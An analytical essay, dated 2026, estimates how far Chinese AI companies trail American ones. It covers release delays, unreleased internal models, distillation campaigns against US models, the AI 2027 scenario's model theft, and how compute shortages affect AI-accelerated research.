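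The center might not publish the answer. In June 2026, Budd (2026), a Republican senator, wrote to two White House officials about reports that the center had been ordered to stop publishing its test results, and asked them to let it continue. The GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 results came out the following month. In October, the administration was planning to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that by November 8 the center had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research.

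Moonshot announced a stronger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in late October. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that it scored higher on the Artificial Analysis index than OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Chinese models do better on that index than on most others. In November, the most recent assessment listed on the center's page was still that of GLM-5.2.

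## Released models and unreleased ones

All the lags measured so far are between released models. AI 2027 focuses on the best model each company can use for its own research, whether or not it has been released, and in the story OpenBrain does not release Agent-2. If American companies wait longer than Chinese ones before releasing their models, public tests make China look closer to America than it is.

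### From the public lag to the internal one

A company's *release delay* is the time between its first internal use of some level of capability and the day it offers that level to the public. The lag between the models in use inside the two companies is then

internal lag = public lag + leader's release delay − follower's release delay.

Suppose an American company starts using a model on January 1 and releases it on April 1. A Chinese company starts using an equally capable model on September 1 and releases it on October 1. The public lag is six months, from April to October, but the internal lag is eight months, from January to September. The internal lag is two months longer because the American company waited three months to release its model and the Chinese company waited one. If both had waited equally long, the two lags would be the same. If the release dates were unchanged but the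 American company had waited one month and the Chinese company three, the internal lag would be four months.

The formula is simple, but the delays are hard to determine. If a company never releases a model, the delay has to run until it releases something equally capable. Companies also keep training models they already use, which is why AI 2027 calls "finishes training" a bit of a misnomer for OpenBrain's Agent-1. In a race to automate AI research, the delay should be measured from when a company's researchers begin using the model.

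### R1 and o1

OpenAI released a preview of o1, its first reasoning model, on September 12, 2024, and the full version in December. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, about four months after the preview and one month after the full version. On Epoch AI's scale, R1 falls between the models OpenAI released in September and the full o1, so neither gap is clearly the right measure of DeepSeek's lag.

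In their footnote on the case, Kokotajlo and colleagues count from o1's launch in December and argue that the true gap was wider than a month. OpenAI had probably worked on o1 for many months, so it presumably had a predecessor about as good as R1 a few months before the launch. They don't mention the o1 preview, which nearly fits that description and had been public since September.

OpenAI's work on the method went back further. In *How useful is the information you get*, a post on the blog of the AI safety group Redwood Research, Buck notes that Q*, the project behind o1, existed by November 2023. That was ten months before the o1 preview and 14 months before R1. Q* was presumably much weaker than R1 then, so 14 months probably overstates the lag. OpenAI most likely reached R1's level sometime in between, and DeepSeek's own release delay would also have to be subtracted.

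In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, a January 2025 essay, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, compared training dates instead. Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet 9 to 12 months before the essay, while DeepSeek had trained V3, the model underneath R1, in November and December. He concluded that V3 came close to American models 7 to 10 months older. By release date, the lag was only six months, because Sonnet came out in June 2024 and V3 in December. Amodei's dates imply a release delay of two to five months for Sonnet and at most about one for V3, and the formula then gives his 7 to 10 months. (Anthropic also released an updated Sonnet in October 2024, and Amodei doesn't say which version he means. If he meant the later one, the public lag was shorter and the delay longer, but the total is the same.) He was arguing for stricter chip controls, so he had a reason to stress the American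 lead, but only an insider could have supplied the dates.

Amodei also thought R1 was a poor guide to later lags, because companies had only just begun using reinforcement learning to train models to reason. Spending $1 million on this training instead of $100,000 was enough for huge gains, so any company with a strong base model could briefly catch up. He expected this to end once the leaders were spending hundreds of millions of dollars on the training. In a written answer to Congress that June, Anthropic (2025) estimated that R1 had temporarily cut the American lead from 18 months to six. Both numbers are higher than the public lags of the time.

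### How long American companies wait

Companies rarely publish when they started using a model. The best substitute is often the date outside testers first had access, since the model must have existed by then. The blogger miclchen collected these dates in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* with an AI model's help and spot-checked them. The table combines some of them with the companies' own statements.

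| Model | First dated sign of it inside the company | Public release | Release delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Initial training finished around August 2022 | March 2023 | About 7 months |
| o1-preview | Q* existed by November 2023 | September 2024 | 10 months from an early version |
| GPT-5 | Testers had it on July 10, 2025 | August 7, 2025 | At least 4 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Testing began on November 13, 2025 | November 24, 2025 | At least 11 days |
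| Claude Opus 4.6 | Testers had it on January 24, 2026 | February 5, 2026 | At least 12 days |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Staff used it from February 24, 2026 | Partners only; the similar Fable 5 came out in June 2026 | About 3.5 months |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI was working on it by August 10, 2026 | September 2026 | At least 3.5 weeks |
| OpenAI's mathematics model | Researchers used it from September 1, 2026 | Still unreleased on October 6, 2026 | More than 5 weeks |

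The delays for GPT-4 and o1 were long. The delays for GPT-5 and the two Opus models look much shorter, but these figures are minimums. Anthropic may have used Opus 4.6 for months before any tester saw it.

### Two models that stayed inside

Claude Mythos Preview has the best-documented delay. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company reviewed an early version for 24 hours to make sure it wouldn't damage internal systems, then opened it to staff on February 24. In tests, the model independently found and exploited unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers, so Anthropic decided against a general release. On April 7 it announced that a small group of partners would use the model for cyber defense.

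The public got a model similar to Mythos Preview in June, when Anthropic released Fable 5, the general-use version of a newer model. Fable 5 has safeguards that block work in high-risk areas such as biology and cybersecurity. scaling01 puts it at 160 on Epoch AI's index and Mythos Preview at 161, so the delay at that level was about three and a half months. Anthropic has also started trying to stop customers from using its models for frontier AI research, according to AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment*, a post from the group behind AI 2027. The gap between what Anthropic's staff and its customers can do in AI research may therefore be larger than the two scores suggest.

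Counting from Mythos Preview makes little difference to Kimi K3's lag. K3 came out 4.4 months after GPT-5.4 Pro and 4.7 months after February 24, when Anthropic's staff got Mythos Preview. The choice of starting date will matter more when a Chinese model matches Mythos Preview. scaling01 forecasts a lag of 11 months from the April announcement, which would be about nine months from Fable 5's launch and more than 12 from the first internal use. The last figure is the least certain, because the February version may have been weaker than the one Anthropic described in April.

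When OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on September 3, it already had a stronger model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* introduced Astra as the world's most intelligent model. OpenAI had begun training the unreleased model on August 28 and set it to work on the hardest open problems in mathematics on September 1. On September 5, a group of about 10,000 agents running on that model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, by proving that the motion of a fluid can break down in finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes the model as "significantly more capable than GPT‑6 Astra". A Chinese company that had matched Astra on its release day would have looked level with America while still being behind the model OpenAI's researchers were using.

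The same model produced the 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI published on October 6. They came from about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says that the average result took about as much compute as three hours of the company's most expensive chatbot service, and that OpenAI was working to release the model responsibly. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. The delay was two to three months if Astra was a version of the mathematics model, and has now passed three months if it wasn't.

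Similarly, when GPT-5 came out in August 2025, OpenAI already had an unreleased model that performed at gold-medal level on the International Mathematical Olympiad's problems. Acharya and Delaney noted in *The Hidden AI Frontier* that the public would not get it for months. The Decoder later reported that OpenAI was still developing it and planned to release a "much better version". The model's advantage was in mathematics, so it doesn't show that OpenAI was equally far ahead of its public models in other areas.

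### Do Chinese companies hold models back?

The follower's delay is the least documented part of the formula. V3's delay of at most a month is one of the few that anyone can estimate. Chinese companies have good reason to release quickly, since a model close to the frontier in July may be unremarkable by October. scaling01 also thinks that American companies test for safety much more thoroughly than Chinese ones, which could add a month to the American delays.

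Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that Alibaba has shown signs of moving toward closed releases. Customers and testers can still use a closed model over the internet on the day it comes out, so a closed release doesn't necessarily mean the company is withholding the model.

A Chinese company could still be hiding a much stronger model, but Nathan Lambert doubts that any is close to having one. After speaking to most of the leading Chinese labs, he wrote in Interconnects that they were short of resources and had no immediate way to scale up training as the big American labs had. He didn't expect an open-weight equivalent of Mythos in 2026. A company might not have told him about a secret model, but it would have needed the chips to train it.

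If American companies wait one to three months to release a model and Chinese companies wait no more than one, the internal lag is up to three months longer than the public one. The public lag was about six months in mid-2026, so the internal lag was probably seven or eight. AI 2027 assumes a six-month lag, and its footnote suggests that this includes unreleased models. If so, it seems to have put China slightly too close.

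### Whether competition shortens the delay

Buck thinks that American companies now release models fairly soon after training and testing them, because their rivals are so close. OpenAI held GPT-4 back for seven months in 2022 and 2023, but it probably couldn't wait that long with a leading model now. Buck guesses that the inside knowledge of an employee at a leading AI company, much of which has nothing to do with new models, is worth about as much as seeing two and a half months into the future.

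Companies also have a financial reason to release models quickly. According to a commentary quoted by the software developer Willison (2026), they earn back much of a model's training cost in the few months after its release, before competitors catch up and prices fall. Each week of delay shortens that period.

In 2026, though, safety concerns and the government delayed some American releases. By late June, Anthropic had kept Mythos Preview from the public for four months. AI Futures Notes adds that the US government had used export controls to delay the deployment of Claude Fable and had restricted GPT-5.6. California and the European Union also require safety work before a public release, which may cause further delays. These delays don't slow a company's internal use of a model much, so they reduce the lag between released models but leave the lag between internal ones almost unchanged.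 scaling01 suspected that the delays were why K3 seemed to have caught up.

Pausing development, unlike delaying a release, reduces a company's actual lead. OpenAI paused parts of its work on Astra in August over cybersecurity concerns, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). Delaying a release only hides the lead and may even extend it because, as Epoch AI points out, followers can't learn from the outputs of a model they can't use.

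Buck expects the delays to grow again if one company pulls ahead because its AIs are speeding up its research. A company that feels safely ahead has less reason to release anything. In AI 2027, for example, OpenBrain releases Agent-1 only after its competitors' public models have matched Agent-0. The leader's release delay therefore depends partly on its lead, so tests of released models would understate the lag most when it is longest.

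Anthropic found that Mythos Preview was above the company's previous trend, but attributed the gains to something other than AI-accelerated research. It concluded that the model couldn't compress two years of progress into one, though it was less confident of this than it had been for any earlier model.

### What outsiders cannot observe

Outsiders can often show that a model existed by a certain date, but can rarely show when researchers started using it or how good it was then. The public learns of some models only by accident. The OpenAI models that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July included one more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's newest public model at the time. OpenAI later called the more capable model an internal research prototype that was "never intended for public release", Gizmodo reported.

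Outside testers can't fill the gap, because they see private models only when companies volunteer access, as Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) explains. The law requires little more. Kwon and Casper (2026) examined AI regulations enacted or proposed in 2025 and found that some apply only to models offered outside the company, while others exempt research without clearly distinguishing it from everyday internal use. California requires companies to report every three months on the risks of the models they use internally, but those reports go to the state's emergency services office. Even a full list of internal models would not show how much compute each company gives them for research, which matters as much in AI 2027 as how capable they are.

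## Catching up through published methods, distillation and theft

In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI. Yet the best Chinese models have stayed only about half a year behind the best American ones. One reason is that a follower can study published research, train on the answers of the leader's models (distillation), or steal the leader's secrets or even its models. China's future lag depends partly on how long these methods keep working.

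### Published research and open models

Once a company has shown that something can be done, its rivals know the effort is worth making. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release, despite limited public information. Several companies built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1, some with several times less training compute.

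Copying takes time, though. Epoch AI points out that even a company that knew immediately how a new model worked would need perhaps three months to train its own, while the leader kept improving. Usually the company has to find out what works first. MiniMax and Zhipu still use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs, and they could skip many of those experiments if published research were detailed enough.

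These delays could account for much of China's lag without any distillation or theft. The AlphaFold team needed seven months, and DeepSeek released R1 four months after the preview of o1. (R1 is not a clean example, because US officials say DeepSeek also used distillation to train it.)

American companies also learn from Chinese ones. DeepSeek has published several methods that American companies are free to use, including a way to save memory and a technique for reinforcement learning. Thinking Machines, an American company, used text generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to start fine-tuning its Inkling model, according to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*. Epoch AI therefore doubts that shared ideas are enough to make up for a tenfold disadvantage in compute. But as long as the leader's methods become known, a competent follower is unlikely to fall years behind.

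### How distillation works

Geoffrey Hinton and two colleagues described the original distillation technique in 2015. A "student" model learns to reproduce the probabilities that a stronger "teacher" assigns to each possible next word. Customers of a closed model can't see those probabilities. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* explains that companies now use a simpler method, in which they collect the teacher's written answers and train the student to predict them.

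Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, for example, selected about 5,000 answers from o1, translated them with another OpenAI model, and used the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further. Their paper was among more than 300 Chinese documents that Reuters reviewed for *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026). A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction was getting repeated use out of one expensive query.

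Distillation helps most at the start of post-training. Lambert explains in *How distillation is used today* that the student has to be trained on the teacher's reasoning as well as its final answers. The student picks up a rough ability from these examples, and its developers then turn to reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems, a program checks the results, and training reinforces whatever led to correct answers. The teacher's answers are little help here because the model has to learn from its own attempts, and generating those attempts takes most of the compute. A model that never gets anything right can't improve this way. Lambert thinks distillation is most useful when a company moves into a new field, such as research-level physics.

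The student also loses some of the teacher's ability. The table uses Epoch AI's figures to compare R1 with four Qwen models that DeepSeek trained on R1's output. Active parameters are the ones a model uses for each word.

| Model | Active parameters | MATH | AIME | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (the teacher) | 37 billion | 97.3% | 79.8% | 71.5% |
| Student | 32 billion | 94.3% | 72.6% | 62.1% |
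| Student | 14 billion | 93.9% | 69.7% | 59.1% |
| Student | 7 billion | 92.8% | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| Student | 1.5 billion | 83.9% | 28.9% | 33.8% |

The 7-billion-parameter student is less than 5 points behind R1 on MATH, the easiest of the three tests, but more than 20 points behind on the other two. Easy tests can therefore make a distilled model look much closer to its teacher than it is.

Epoch AI tentatively estimates that distillation lets a company reach broadly similar abilities with several times less compute, but not ten times less. The evidence is thin. For instance, the open American model Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as much text, but distillation was only one part of its training.

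### The accusations and the crackdown

OpenAI began raising the issue privately soon after R1 came out. In a memo to a House committee on February 12, 2026, it accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American models and said it had detected new ways around its defenses, according to Taipei Times (2026).

Eleven days later, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese labs of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. MiniMax and Moonshot mainly wanted Claude's skill at coding and using tools. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

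Lambert, who helped build Olmo 3, estimated that at 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, MiniMax and Moonshot would have collected 150 to 400 billion tokens, enough to make a real difference to a model's post-training. Lambert called the effect of DeepSeek's share negligible. On the same assumption, DeepSeek collected between 1.5 and 3.75 billion tokens, not far below the 4 billion that Epoch AI thinks are enough to distill R1. That many tokens would have had more than a negligible effect if they had all been worked solutions, but DeepSeek also used Claude to grade answers and to write politically acceptable replies to sensitive questions.

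Mahmood told a House committee in April that Google and xAI have made similar accusations. That month Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, issued a memo against foreign distillation campaigns. He warned that these campaigns could produce models that appear comparable on selected benchmarks at a fraction of the cost, according to the security association ASIS. The House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved a bill on such campaigns.

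The government went further in September. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They called distillation the core of these companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement". The same month, Anthropic raised its own count to nearly 200 million suspicious exchanges that it had intercepted and linked to Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai, according to The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026).

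The public defense has come mostly from Chinese officials. When US officials complained at a meeting in Chengdu in July, their Chinese counterparts called distillation a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against theft of intellectual property but made no firm commitments. Martindale (2026) reported in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that by September Beijing was threatening countermeasures if Washington tried to constrain Chinese models. Alibaba, whose researchers had openly described training Qwen models on text from GPT-4, did not respond to Reuters. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations told Reuters that distillation was only one factor, alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

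Distillation is not itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' output to train competitors. Anthropic has asked Congress to clarify that distillation attacks are illegal. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that, as of mid-October, Washington had not put any Chinese developer on its trade blacklist over the practice, so most of the crackdown consisted of the companies' own defenses. Anthropic, for example, stopped users from editing a conversation's history in ways that could expose Claude's reasoning. Other routes are harder to close. For example, Martindale notes that Chinese companies can buy records of other people's conversations with American models.

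### How much of China's performance it explains

A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason China has narrowed the gap. But the published evidence mostly shows how much text Chinese companies collected, not how much it improved their models. Lambert doesn't think distillation is crucial to Chinese labs' post-training results. Adding another model's answers to a training program is a research problem in itself, and it sometimes makes the model being trained worse.

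Beren Millidge of the AI company Zyphra goes further in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), arguing that cutting off distillation wouldn't slow Chinese labs much. DeepSeek had already trained an experimental version of R1 by reinforcement learning alone, without any worked examples. It worked, though it was less efficient and somewhat erratic. Millidge adds that American companies pay human experts billions of dollars, through firms such as Scale and Mercor, to write out their reasoning. Chinese companies could hire Chinese experts to do the same, but they use American models instead, mainly because that is cheaper.

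Both men have worked on models trained partly on other models' output, so they have a reason to defend the practice. But their technical point is strong, because much of a model's ability now comes from reinforcement learning, which nobody can distill. Timing also supports them. Lambert thinks Fable 5 came out too late for GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 to have been trained on its output.

The most specific estimate on the other side reportedly comes from DeepSeek. According to The News International, which doesn't say how it learned this, the company's researchers estimated internally in October that losing distillation completely would put them nine months behind instead of three to six. The nine-month figure that Ahmed reported the next day probably comes from this estimate. If the estimate is right, distillation saves DeepSeek a significant three to six months, but the company would still be less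 than a year behind without it.

Anthropic's September count of distillation was about 12 times its February count, yet China's lag on Epoch AI's index stayed at around six months. Either the extra text helped little, or it offset something else holding China back, such as a shortage of compute. The comparison is loose because the two counts cover different companies, Anthropic may have become better at detecting distillation, and some models trained on that text may not be out yet.

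The Business Times reported that better defenses against distillation helped delay Z.ai's GLM-5.5. This is stronger evidence that distillation matters, at least to that company. The delay fits the prediction in Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* that independent labs would suffer most from a crackdown, and large companies with their own data much less. The post calls the loss a temporary setback. If that's right, a successful crackdown would add a few months to China's lag while companies built up their own sources of data. After that, losing access to distillation would widen the lag only when American companies moved into fields where Chinese models had no starting point.

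### The theft of Agent-2

In AI 2027, the theft of Agent-2 cuts DeepCent's lag from six months to two over the following half year. The theft gives DeepCent a model it could not yet have built, which then speeds up its own research.

The scenario's figures allow a rough estimate of what the lag would have been without the theft. OpenBrain's AIs make its algorithmic research three times as fast around February 2027 and ten times as fast in June. DeepCent starts from the same model in February but doesn't reach the tenfold speedup until August. It therefore takes six months to make the progress OpenBrain made in four, which is two thirds of OpenBrain's speed.

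If DeepCent had not stolen Agent-2 but had kept its lag constant, it would still have been six months behind in August 2027. If it had progressed through each stage at two thirds of OpenBrain's speed, its lag would have grown by one month in every three. Over the 13 months from mid-2026, that would have added a little more than four months, bringing the lag to about ten. With that lag, DeepCent's AIs would have been multiplying its research speed by two or three in August 2027, while OpenBrain's were multiplying its speed by 25.

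By this estimate, the theft takes four to eight months off the lag. The ten-month figure may be too high, because China pools more of its chips over the story, or too low, because DeepCent's two-thirds speed already includes the benefit of Agent-2 and the secrets that spies pass on. But the close race in 2027 depends on the theft. Without it, the committee in October would probably be voting with a lead of six months or more, and going back to a safer model would not have let DeepCent catch up by December.

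The theft also works only once. By August, Kokotajlo and colleagues write, the Chinese "will have to train their own models from now on".

A single number summarizes this forecast poorly because the lag depends on whether the theft succeeds. DeepCent would be about two months behind in August 2027 if it does, and six to ten months behind if it doesn't. If the two outcomes are equally likely, the average is around five months, which would be wrong in both cases. The real lag of about six months in mid-2026 matches the scenario before the theft, so it isn't evidence for or against a two-month lag in 2027.

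### Whether a copier can take the lead

Epoch AI argues that copying and distillation mainly help a company catch up, and that it can overtake the leader only by innovating faster. A follower can't copy a model that doesn't exist yet. It also gains less from copying as it gets closer, because there is less left to learn from the leader.

Lambert objects that a student model can surpass its teacher. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was for a time better than Anthropic's larger Opus model, and Lambert thinks this was largely because Anthropic had trained it on Opus's output. A Chinese company can also combine the strengths of several teachers, and the three US agencies accuse Chinese developers of trying to do that with Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. But Anthropic had as much compute for Sonnet as for Opus and knew how it had built both. A follower with much less compute would find it harder to surpass its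 teacher. The Shanghai researchers who distilled o1 warned that relying too heavily on distillation could stifle original work.

So the argument holds for a company that only copies. A company that catches up by copying could then take the lead with a discovery of its own, and it could use the compute it saved to look for one.

If American companies stopped releasing their best models, distillation would slow down. A company can collect a model's answers only after the model is released, and then it has to train its own. If the leader released a model two months after starting to use it internally, and training took three months, a company that depended on distillation would be at least five months behind the leader's internal model. If the release delay rose to six months, the company would be at least nine months behind.

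A short delay in releasing models might not matter much. Lambert finds that the strongest model is often not the best teacher, so followers could keep learning from slightly older ones. Interconnected likewise expects delayed or restricted releases to change little, because not every Chinese lab needs distillation. Withholding models from business customers would also cost the leading labs sales, and Lambert doesn't expect any of them to do it soon.

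In AI 2027, though, OpenBrain holds its best models back. It has Agent-3 in March 2027 but releases only a smaller version, Agent-3-mini, in July. DeepCent could learn from Agent-3-mini's answers, but only four months after OpenBrain had the full model, and by September OpenBrain has Agent-4. On that schedule, distillation could not have brought DeepCent within two months of OpenBrain. Withholding models leaves a follower less to learn by legal means and gives it more to gain from theft.

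## Whether less compute means falling further behind

By August 2027 in the story, DeepCent is two months behind and has no more models to steal. AI 2027 predicts the gap will grow from there, because DeepCent has 10% of the world's compute and OpenBrain has 20%. The argument is that a company with fewer chips improves its AI more slowly, its weaker AI gives its researchers less help, and it falls further behind. Real Chinese companies have faced a larger shortage than DeepCent's for years, yet their lag has stayed at around six months, so either the argument is wrong or something has been offsetting the shortage.

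### What the chips are for

Once AI does most of the research, a company needs chips to run both its AI researchers and the experiments they design. In June 2027, OpenBrain uses 6% of its compute to run 250,000 copies of Agent-3 and 25% for experiments. In *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario, Dean (2025) expects experiments to grow to 35% of the leading company's compute, with another 20% used to generate training data.

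Experiments are the tighter limit. In March 2027, OpenBrain's copies of Agent-3 do the work of 50,000 of the best human coders, each sped up 30 times, but algorithmic progress is only four times as fast as it would be without AI. In September, the 300,000 copies of Agent-4 each do a year's thinking every week, but progress is only 50 times as fast, because they have to wait for experiments to finish.

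If DeepCent divides its compute the same way, it can run half as many AI researchers and half as many experiments. AI 2027 treats the added difficulty of running a mix of weaker chips as mostly a software problem that Agent-2 soon solves, which leaves the shortage of chips as the remaining hardware problem.

### From two months to three

In August 2027, DeepCent's progress multiplier is 10 and OpenBrain's is 25. If both stayed fixed, OpenBrain would need only 10/25, or 0.4, of a month to make the progress that DeepCent makes in a month. DeepCent would fall another 0.6 months behind each month, so its lag would grow from two months in August to 2 + 3 × 0.6 = 3.8 months by November. In the scenario, the November lag is three months.

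This calculation assumes that no secrets leak, that only algorithms improve, and that the multipliers don't change. Adding ordinary growth in compute makes little difference. The two companies then progress at 5.5 and 13 times the normal pace, and the lag reaches 3.7 months.

The main problem is assuming that the multipliers stay fixed. DeepCent in August is where OpenBrain was in June, so its multiplier of 10 should be compared with OpenBrain's in June, which was also 10. OpenBrain's multiplier then rose to 25 over two months.

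If research speed depended only on the quality of a company's AI, DeepCent would also take two months to make the same progress. It would reach OpenBrain's August level in October, still two months behind, even though OpenBrain's multiplier would have risen to 50 by then. The lag grows only if DeepCent takes longer than OpenBrain did to get through each stage, which a shortage of compute would cause.

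In *Takeoff Forecast*, another supplement, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) give figures that allow a better estimate. They define the multiplier as the speedup a company's AIs would provide with OpenBrain's staff and chips, so DeepCent's multiplier of 10 doesn't account for its shortage of compute. They estimate that researchers with a tenth of the compute would work at 40% of their usual pace. If every halving of compute has the same effect, researchers with half the compute would work at about 75%. They also guess that 30 times as many AI researchers would triple progress, so by the same logic, half as many would make about 80% as much progress.

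Together, these put DeepCent at 0.75 × 0.8, or 60%, of OpenBrain's speed at the same stage. Its lag then grows by 0.4 months every month, from two months in August to 3.2 in November. Rounding can reconcile this rate with the story's figures. A lag of 1.6 months in August would round to two months in August, September and October, and to three in November. A lag growing by 0.6 months a month wouldn't fit those figures from any starting point.

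The scenario's three-month figure is therefore consistent with its supplements. But DeepCent loses ground at a steady rate of 0.4 months per month, so its total lag would be just under seven months after a year.

### How much research depends on compute

There is very little evidence for the estimate that research with a tenth of the compute would go at 40% of the pace. Kokotajlo and Lifland started from a Slack poll of six AI safety researchers, whose answers ranged from 20% to 100%, with a median of 60%. In a Twitter poll with 185 responses, the median answer was that ten times as much compute would make research between 1.2 and 2 times as fast. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered the 60% to 40% because they thought work at the leading companies needed more compute than the work of the people polled. They call the surveys informal and "better than nothing".

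The true figure matters for the whole argument about rapid AI progress. As Astral Codex Ten describes the dispute, some people expect a shortage of chips to slow everything down, and AI 2027 answers that smarter researchers use chips more efficiently. Skeptics reply that finding those efficiencies takes experiments, which also require chips.

The table shows what both sides' positions would mean for China. It starts from different assumptions about how much research slows with a tenth of the compute. For each, it shows how much a company would gain if its researchers worked 30 times as fast with the same chips, and how DeepCent would do with half of OpenBrain's compute. It doesn't account for DeepCent having fewer AI researchers.

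| Pace with a tenth of the compute | Speedup if researchers work 30 times as fast | DeepCent's pace at the same stage | DeepCent's lag in November, in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 63% | 15x | 87% | 2.4 |
| 40% | 8x | 76% | 2.7 |
| 25% | 4x | 66% | 3.0 |
| 16% | 2x | 57% | 3.3 |

The more research depends on compute, the faster DeepCent falls behind, but the less AI speeds up research for anyone, so each month of lag contains less progress. If research depends little on compute, AI can speed it up enormously, but DeepCent's compute shortage hardly slows the company down. A skeptic who thinks chips limit everything should therefore expect China's lag to grow, but the growth to matter less than it does in the scenario.

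In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). METR attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI itself.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts AI's share below 50%. When AI makes researchers more productive, they have more ideas to test, so the company has a strong reason to give them more chips. Some of the acceleration then comes from the chips. Tadepalli uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which

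software progress ∝ (research labor)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45.

With the same labor and a tenth of the compute, this gives 35% of the pace, close to Kokotajlo and Lifland's 40%. The agreement is mildly reassuring, but Greenblatt's exponents are also a modeling choice.

The model also gives an estimate of how much American companies gain by buying chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* cites forecasts that imply roughly fourfold growth in OpenAI's and Anthropic's computing capacity during 2026. If compute for research grew as fast, it would multiply the pace by 4^0.45, or about 1.9, before allowing for new ideas becoming harder to find. A Chinese company that couldn't buy those chips would miss that gain even if its AIs were just as good.

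A proper test would require data on how much compute each company gives its researchers. Anthropic has started to report its own allocation in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. A comparison would be possible if Moonshot or DeepSeek published the same figures.

### Better algorithms and smaller training runs

*My picture of the present in AI* estimates that perhaps 60% or 80% of AI progress comes from algorithms, more than the half that AI 2027 assumes. Jared Kaplan, a cofounder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, likewise wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 4, 2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and outsiders have usually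 overestimated the number.

AI 2027 predicted much larger training runs. Agent-0, OpenBrain's public model in late 2025, took 10^27 operations to train, and Agent-1 took four times as many. A run of 10^26 operations would need about 32,000 H100s for three months if they ran at 40% of their theoretical speed. Dean estimates that China's four largest internet companies together owned the equivalent of more than 700,000 H100s at the end of 2024. They could therefore have done a single run of 10^26 operations, at least if they knew what Anthropic knows about algorithms.

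Discovering those algorithms takes the most compute. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, which is consistent with companies using most of their chips to find out what works. If they do, the shortage would hurt China mainly by limiting its experiments, as it does in AI 2027, and a Chinese company could avoid running many of those experiments by learning the results from someone else.

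Measurements of algorithmic progress are too rough to settle how much such knowledge is worth. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reports that the compute needed to train a model of a given capability falls severalfold each year, possibly tenfold or more. But it also notes that relaxing some of the statistical assumptions could change some estimates by almost a factor of ten.

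A Chinese company that always had the leader's latest methods but only a tenth of its training compute could match a model once algorithms had become ten times more efficient. That would take 25 months if efficiency tripled every year, or 12 months if it improved tenfold every year. The real lag has been about six months. Some Chinese companies must therefore have made up the difference with better methods or data of their own, or trained with much more than a tenth of the leader's compute. Kaplan's figure makes the last explanation more plausible than it used to look.

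Epoch AI also suspects that most of this progress comes from better data, so that "algorithmic progress" may be a misnomer. That would help a follower, which can buy data or get some of it through distillation. But making data still takes chips, and Dean forecasts that the follower will have a fifth of the leader's compute.

Efficiency gains let a company reach a given level of capability with fewer chips. DeepSeek's cheap training runs are often cited as proof that such gains can replace chips, and Z.ai's claims for GLM-5.4 suggest the same. But once a company publishes its methods, as DeepSeek usually does, an American rival can apply them to a much larger stock of chips. To pass a rival that has more chips, a company would have to keep its methods secret or continue to find better ones.

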